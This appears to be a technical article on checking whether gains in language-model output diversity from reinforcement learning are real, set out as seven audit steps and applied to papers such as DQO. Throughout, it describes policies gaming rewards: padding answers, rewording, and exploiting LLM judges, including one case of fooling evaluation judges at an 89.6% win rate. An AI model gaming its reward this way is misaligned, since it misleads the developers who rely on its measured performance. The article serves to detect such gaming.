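Checking more of the response helps only as far as the checker is reliable. The rewriting method first uses a simple program to compare the final answer with the known one. If they match, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judges whether the reasoning is valid. This second step can reject a correct answer with nonsense attached, which a check on the answer alone would accept. But nobody has compared the judge's verdicts on reasoning with those of people, which *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* lists as a limitation. The same judge also decides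 which rewrites go into the final training data, so an error that the policy learns to exploit would pass that later check too. Using a different judge for the later check would catch some of these errors.

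## Testing whether a reported gain in diversity is real

Safeguards in the reward reduce gaming but don't rule it out, so a developer still has to check what kind of variation raised the diversity score. The seven checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work. Nearly all require the responses themselves, so readers can't repeat them if a paper reports only scores.

### Sampling the starting model at several temperatures

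Raising the temperature makes almost any model's responses more varied but usually lowers their quality. To find out whether training did more than that, we can sample the starting model at several temperatures, such as 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, and measure quality and diversity at each. If training helped, the trained model will be more diverse than the starting model at the same quality. If the starting model matches it on both measures at a temperature of 1.3, raising the temperature would have worked as well as training.

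The choice of baseline matters because training on quality alone narrows a model's output, so any diversity reward looks good by comparison. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, DARLING's 8B model produced 3.41 more distinct meanings per ten responses than the model trained on quality alone, but only 0.21 more than the starting model. DARLING had mostly preserved existing variety while quality rose, which is useful, but it added little new variety.

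### Removing extra text

The second check is to compare responses of equal length, either by cutting them all to the same number of words or by pairing responses of similar length. If the gain disappears, a change in length probably caused it. Either shortening or lengthening responses can produce a gain, since shorter responses raise distinct-n and padding raises embedding dispersion.

The third check is to cut everything after the answer from both models' responses and score them again. Suppose the trained model writes "I will go swimming" three times, each followed by unrelated text as long as the answer. Under the rough assumptions used earlier, the embeddings have a cosine of 0.5 and the set has a Vendi score of 2.4, the same as set C. After the cut, C stays at 2.4 but the padded set falls to 1.0, and a fall like this suggests padding.

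On mathematics problems, a program can cut off each response at the first marked final answer. Open-ended responses rarely have such a marker, but we can often extract the part the user asked for, such as the name of a shop or a city, and count how many different ones there are. Neither method detects padding that comes before the answer.

### Scoring sets that should do badly

For the fourth check, we use the same metric to score control sets that we already know lack useful variety. It helps to build these controls from the trained model's own responses, because they then match those responses in subject and length. We can shuffle the words within each response, add random words, replace a set with paraphrases of one of its responses, or swap in responses to other prompts.

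Distinct-2 fails all four controls on the Saturday example, because each can score higher than the three plans in set C, which score 0.67. Shuffling the words in each plan can raise the score to 1.00, for instance with "swimming I go will", "go shopping will I" and "home stay I will". Adding ten nonsense words to each response in set R gives a score of 0.85. The paraphrases in set P score 1.00, as do three unrelated facts with no words in common. With the cosines assumed earlier, the Vendi score is lower for the paraphrases (1.6) than for C (2.4), but higher for the unrelated facts (3.0).

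If a control set scores as high as the trained model, the score can't show that the gain is real. The match doesn't prove gaming either, because the model may have raised its score another way. The paraphrase control also shows how much of a gain rewording could explain. For example, if training raised the average Vendi score from 1.2 to 1.6 and paraphrases of a single answer also score 1.6, rewording could account for the whole gain.

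### Counting only good responses

The fifth check uses effective semantic diversity, introduced in the first section. Gaming is likely if diversity rises over all responses but the number of different good ones stays flat or falls. Dividing that number by the number of good responses, instead of the number sampled, can hide this. Suppose the starting model gives nine good responses out of ten, with three different plans among them, and the trained model gives five good ones out of ten, also with three plans. Diversity per good response rises from 0.33 to 0.60, but a user who samples ten responses still gets three different good plans.

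We can also compare texts of equal quality. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, did this in two trials with human writers, some of whom had an AI assistant. They offered half the writers a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. In the second trial, 400 people wrote short pitches for a camera. Among writers with an assistant, those offered the originality bonus wrote more varied pitches, but their pitches also scored somewhat lower on technical quality. Jo and Raghavan therefore compared only pitches with the same quality score. The difference in diversity remained at every score from 5 to the maximum of 8, so weaker writing alone couldn't explain it.

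### Metrics that played no part in training

The sixth check uses held-out metrics, which are kept out of training and used only to evaluate the result. If the rewarded metric rises while the held-out ones stay flat or get worse, the policy has probably learned something specific to the reward. Researchers should choose the held-out metrics before seeing the results. Otherwise they can unintentionally report the ones that happened to improve.

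Jo and Raghavan registered seven embedding models and four lexical metrics in advance, and drew conclusions from the overall pattern. The choice of metrics mattered in their first trial, in which 200 people wrote short stories. The assistant's first complete drafts were much more alike than the stories people finally submitted. In the submitted stories, the lexical metrics showed almost no difference between writers with and without an assistant, but the embedding metrics still showed more similarity among stories written with one. If they had used only lexical metrics, they would have concluded that editing had removed the assistant's effect.

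In 19 of the 28 embedding comparisons across both trials, texts written with an assistant were significantly more similar to each other. Because seven encoders scored the same texts, the comparisons aren't 28 separate pieces of evidence, and Jo and Raghavan treat them as related measurements of one thing.

In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) used eight diversity metrics to select data and reserved four others to evaluate it. The data were requests for training a model to call software functions, such as one that looks up a share price. A language model proposed several candidate requests at a time, a filter removed unsuitable ones, and a program kept those that added most to the eight metrics. Selecting data this way can exploit a metric just as reinforcement learning can. They used the four reserved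 metrics to compare the resulting 1,793 requests with equally large samples from two existing datasets, ToolAce (which they had paraphrased to make it more varied) and APIGen.

| Held-out metric | What it measures | New requests | ToolAce, paraphrased | APIGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simpson's index | Chance that two randomly chosen words differ | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| Tree edit distance | Changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical structure into another's | 23.4 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
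| Cluster entropy | How evenly the requests spread over clusters of embeddings | 10.77 | 10.80 | 10.67 |
| Semantic spread | Average distance of the embeddings from their centre | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The new requests score best on three of the four metrics and slightly below the best score on the fourth, cluster entropy. That difference means little because all three datasets are close to the highest possible value for 1,793 requests, $\log_2 1793 = 10.81$.

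The win on semantic spread is also weak evidence. One of the eight metrics that guided the selection was mean pairwise distance. For $k$ unit vectors $e_i$ with average $\bar e$,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \|e_i-\bar e\|^2 = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{MPD}$$

so the average squared distance from the centre is just a rescaled version of the mean pairwise distance. Semantic spread averages the distances without squaring them, but with the same encoder the two metrics will nearly always rise together.

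In a smaller test, Greenstein and colleagues compared 90 requests selected over several rounds with 90 selected in a single round. The extra rounds improved most of the metrics that guided the selection, but made no significant difference to Simpson's index or tree edit distance. The gains on held-out metrics must therefore have come from the two based on embeddings. With so few requests, the test could have missed a small gain in the other two.

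A model trained on the new requests scored 85.2% on an established function-calling benchmark, compared with 77.8% and 77.1% for models trained on the other two datasets. This is a better sign that the variety was useful, but the datasets also differed in other ways, including how their authors chose the wrong functions offered alongside the right one.

### When the reward and the check fail together

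Metrics that all rely on n-grams, or that all use the same encoder, tend to make the same mistakes, so a gain on several of them is little better evidence than a gain on one. Even metrics of different kinds can fail together. For example, if a model adds a second problem after a correct solution, the extra text adds new n-grams and also changes the embedding, so distinct-4 would seem to confirm a false gain from an embedding reward. Removing everything after the answer and measuring diversity again would expose the false gain.

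The same applies to judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this for quality rewards in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using one language model to judge each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Three other models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which were not used in training, judged the answers afterwards.

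Every 25 training steps, they computed the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising until the end of training, while the outside judges' scores peaked midway. A developer should therefore compute held-out metrics throughout training, not just at the end.

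The outside judges were also limited by the rubric, and their preference reversed when Mahmoud and colleagues removed it. On medical questions, the three judges preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were 2.8 times as long and more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, so padding raised scores even when the judge applied the rubric correctly.

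Replacing the judge tests whether the first judge applied the definition of diversity correctly, but not whether the definition is sound. If the instructions count a new reason for the same plan as a new answer, a better judge with the same instructions will count it too. At least one held-out measure should therefore use a different definition, such as the number of different plans regardless of the reasons given.

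Mahmoud and colleagues checked the three judges against medical and science experts. The judges' agreement with the experts was within the range reported between experts, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out errors that all the models share. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic judges, describes a case of shared error. Policies trained with judges that reason before deciding also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation, reaching a win rate of 89.6% on creative writing.

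### Reading the responses

In the last check, people read response sets without knowing which model wrote them. They read a random sample as well as the sets whose scores rose most, and list the different answers in each set before rating it. If they list no more answers for the trained model than for the starting model, or if the only differences they name are in layout, names and added remarks, the gain is probably not in content. Greenstein and colleagues had people check 100 requests from each dataset without seeing the dataset's name. The new requests scored 0.870 for quality, compared with 0.902 for ToolAce and 0.797 for APIGen, so malformed requests are unlikely to explain their diversity.

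Automatic readers may help people choose what to examine. *Checking the Checkers* mentions an auditing program that flagged all six runs in which a policy had exploited its judge, although it had no information about the judge. However, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such exploits are still difficult to find from the responses alone.

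### Auditing the comparison of DQO with other methods

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* compares DQO with training on quality alone, with a likelihood-based method that gives extra reward to responses the policy was unlikely to write, and with an entropy-based method that rewards randomness in each token choice. The table shows part of the comparison, with self-BLEU subtracted from 1 so that higher values mean more diversity.

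| Method | GSM8K: distinct-4 | GSM8K: 1 − self-BLEU | GSM8K: pass@10 | Dolly: distinct-4 | Dolly: 1 − self-BLEU | Dolly: quality of one response | Dolly: best of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality only | 0.32 | 0.09 | 87.9% | 0.64 | 0.41 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Likelihood-based | 0.86 | 0.53 | 80.4% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| Entropy-based | 0.38 | 0.12 | 92.6% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
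| DQO | 0.42 | 0.14 | 91.2% | 0.69 | 0.46 | 5.92 | 8.74 |

The table can show whether the variety that distinct-n and self-BLEU detect was useful, but not that a policy gamed those metrics, because none of these methods used either one as a reward.

On GSM8K, the likelihood-based method has by far the highest distinct-4, but ten of its responses are less likely to include a correct one than ten from the model trained on quality alone. The 7.5-point gap is too large to be chance on a test set of 1,319 problems, though an unlucky training run could explain part of it. The settings may also have been unsuitable, because they came from the method's original paper.

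The scores don't show what the extra variety is. The policy may have tried unusual methods that failed, written garbled reasoning, or presented correct answers in a form the checker didn't recognize. It may also have added text after its answers, which would raise distinct-4 but wouldn't by itself explain the lower accuracy. A high distinct-4 doesn't always come with fewer solved problems. DQO with a diversity weight of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1 on the identity matrix reached a distinct-4 of 0.88 and a pass@10 of 91.3%.

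Cutting each response at its first final answer would show whether padding is responsible for the high distinct-4 score. If the score fell from 0.86 to near the quality-only model's 0.32 (with its responses cut the same way), most of the variety was in the added text. If it stayed high, the next step would be to score only the correct responses and read a sample to see whether they differ in method or only in wording.

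On Dolly, the entropy-based method has the highest lexical scores in the paper but the lowest quality. Even the best of its ten responses scores only 7.70, compared with 8.39 for the best of ten from the quality-only model. We would expect this pattern from a model sampled at too high a temperature. A model can have that much lexical variety without the lower quality, since DQO with a diversity weight of 1.5 had a distinct-4 of 0.79 and a quality of 5.47.

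The temperature check would be decisive here. We would raise the quality-only model's temperature until its distinct-4 reached 0.75, then check its quality score. If the model scored at least 4.71, the entropy reward did no better than raising the temperature. The paper compares models across temperatures only for DQO and the quality-only model, and DQO does better. Response lengths would also help, but the paper doesn't report them.

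DQO's most convincing results are on GSM8K. Its reward used embeddings and a model that scores whole responses, while pass@10 depends on whether the final answer is correct, so pass@10 is a held-out measure of a different kind. It rose by 3.3 points with almost no change in the accuracy of single responses. The entropy-based method did at least as well on pass@10, despite a lower distinct-4. The Dolly quality scores are weaker evidence because they come from the reward model used in training.

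The evidence that DQO's responses vary more in meaning comes mainly from GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Its published explanations are a reason for caution, because they cite differences that a policy can easily produce. The explanation for Dolly cites more varied formatting. The one for a story-writing task cites new names and professions, but also notes that the stories kept a similar structure, with retired people looking back on their lives.

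The paper describes the judge's ratings as highly correlated with human ratings in its 18-prompt study, but the correlation calculated from the published ratings is only 0.41, too low to rule out chance with so few prompts. The human ratings are better evidence for DQO than the judge's scores. People found DQO's responses more varied on 17 of the 18 prompts and rated the two models equal on the other. But they gave only a preference between the two models, so we can't tell whether they noticed new answers or new wording. Asking new readers to list the different answers in each set would show which it was.
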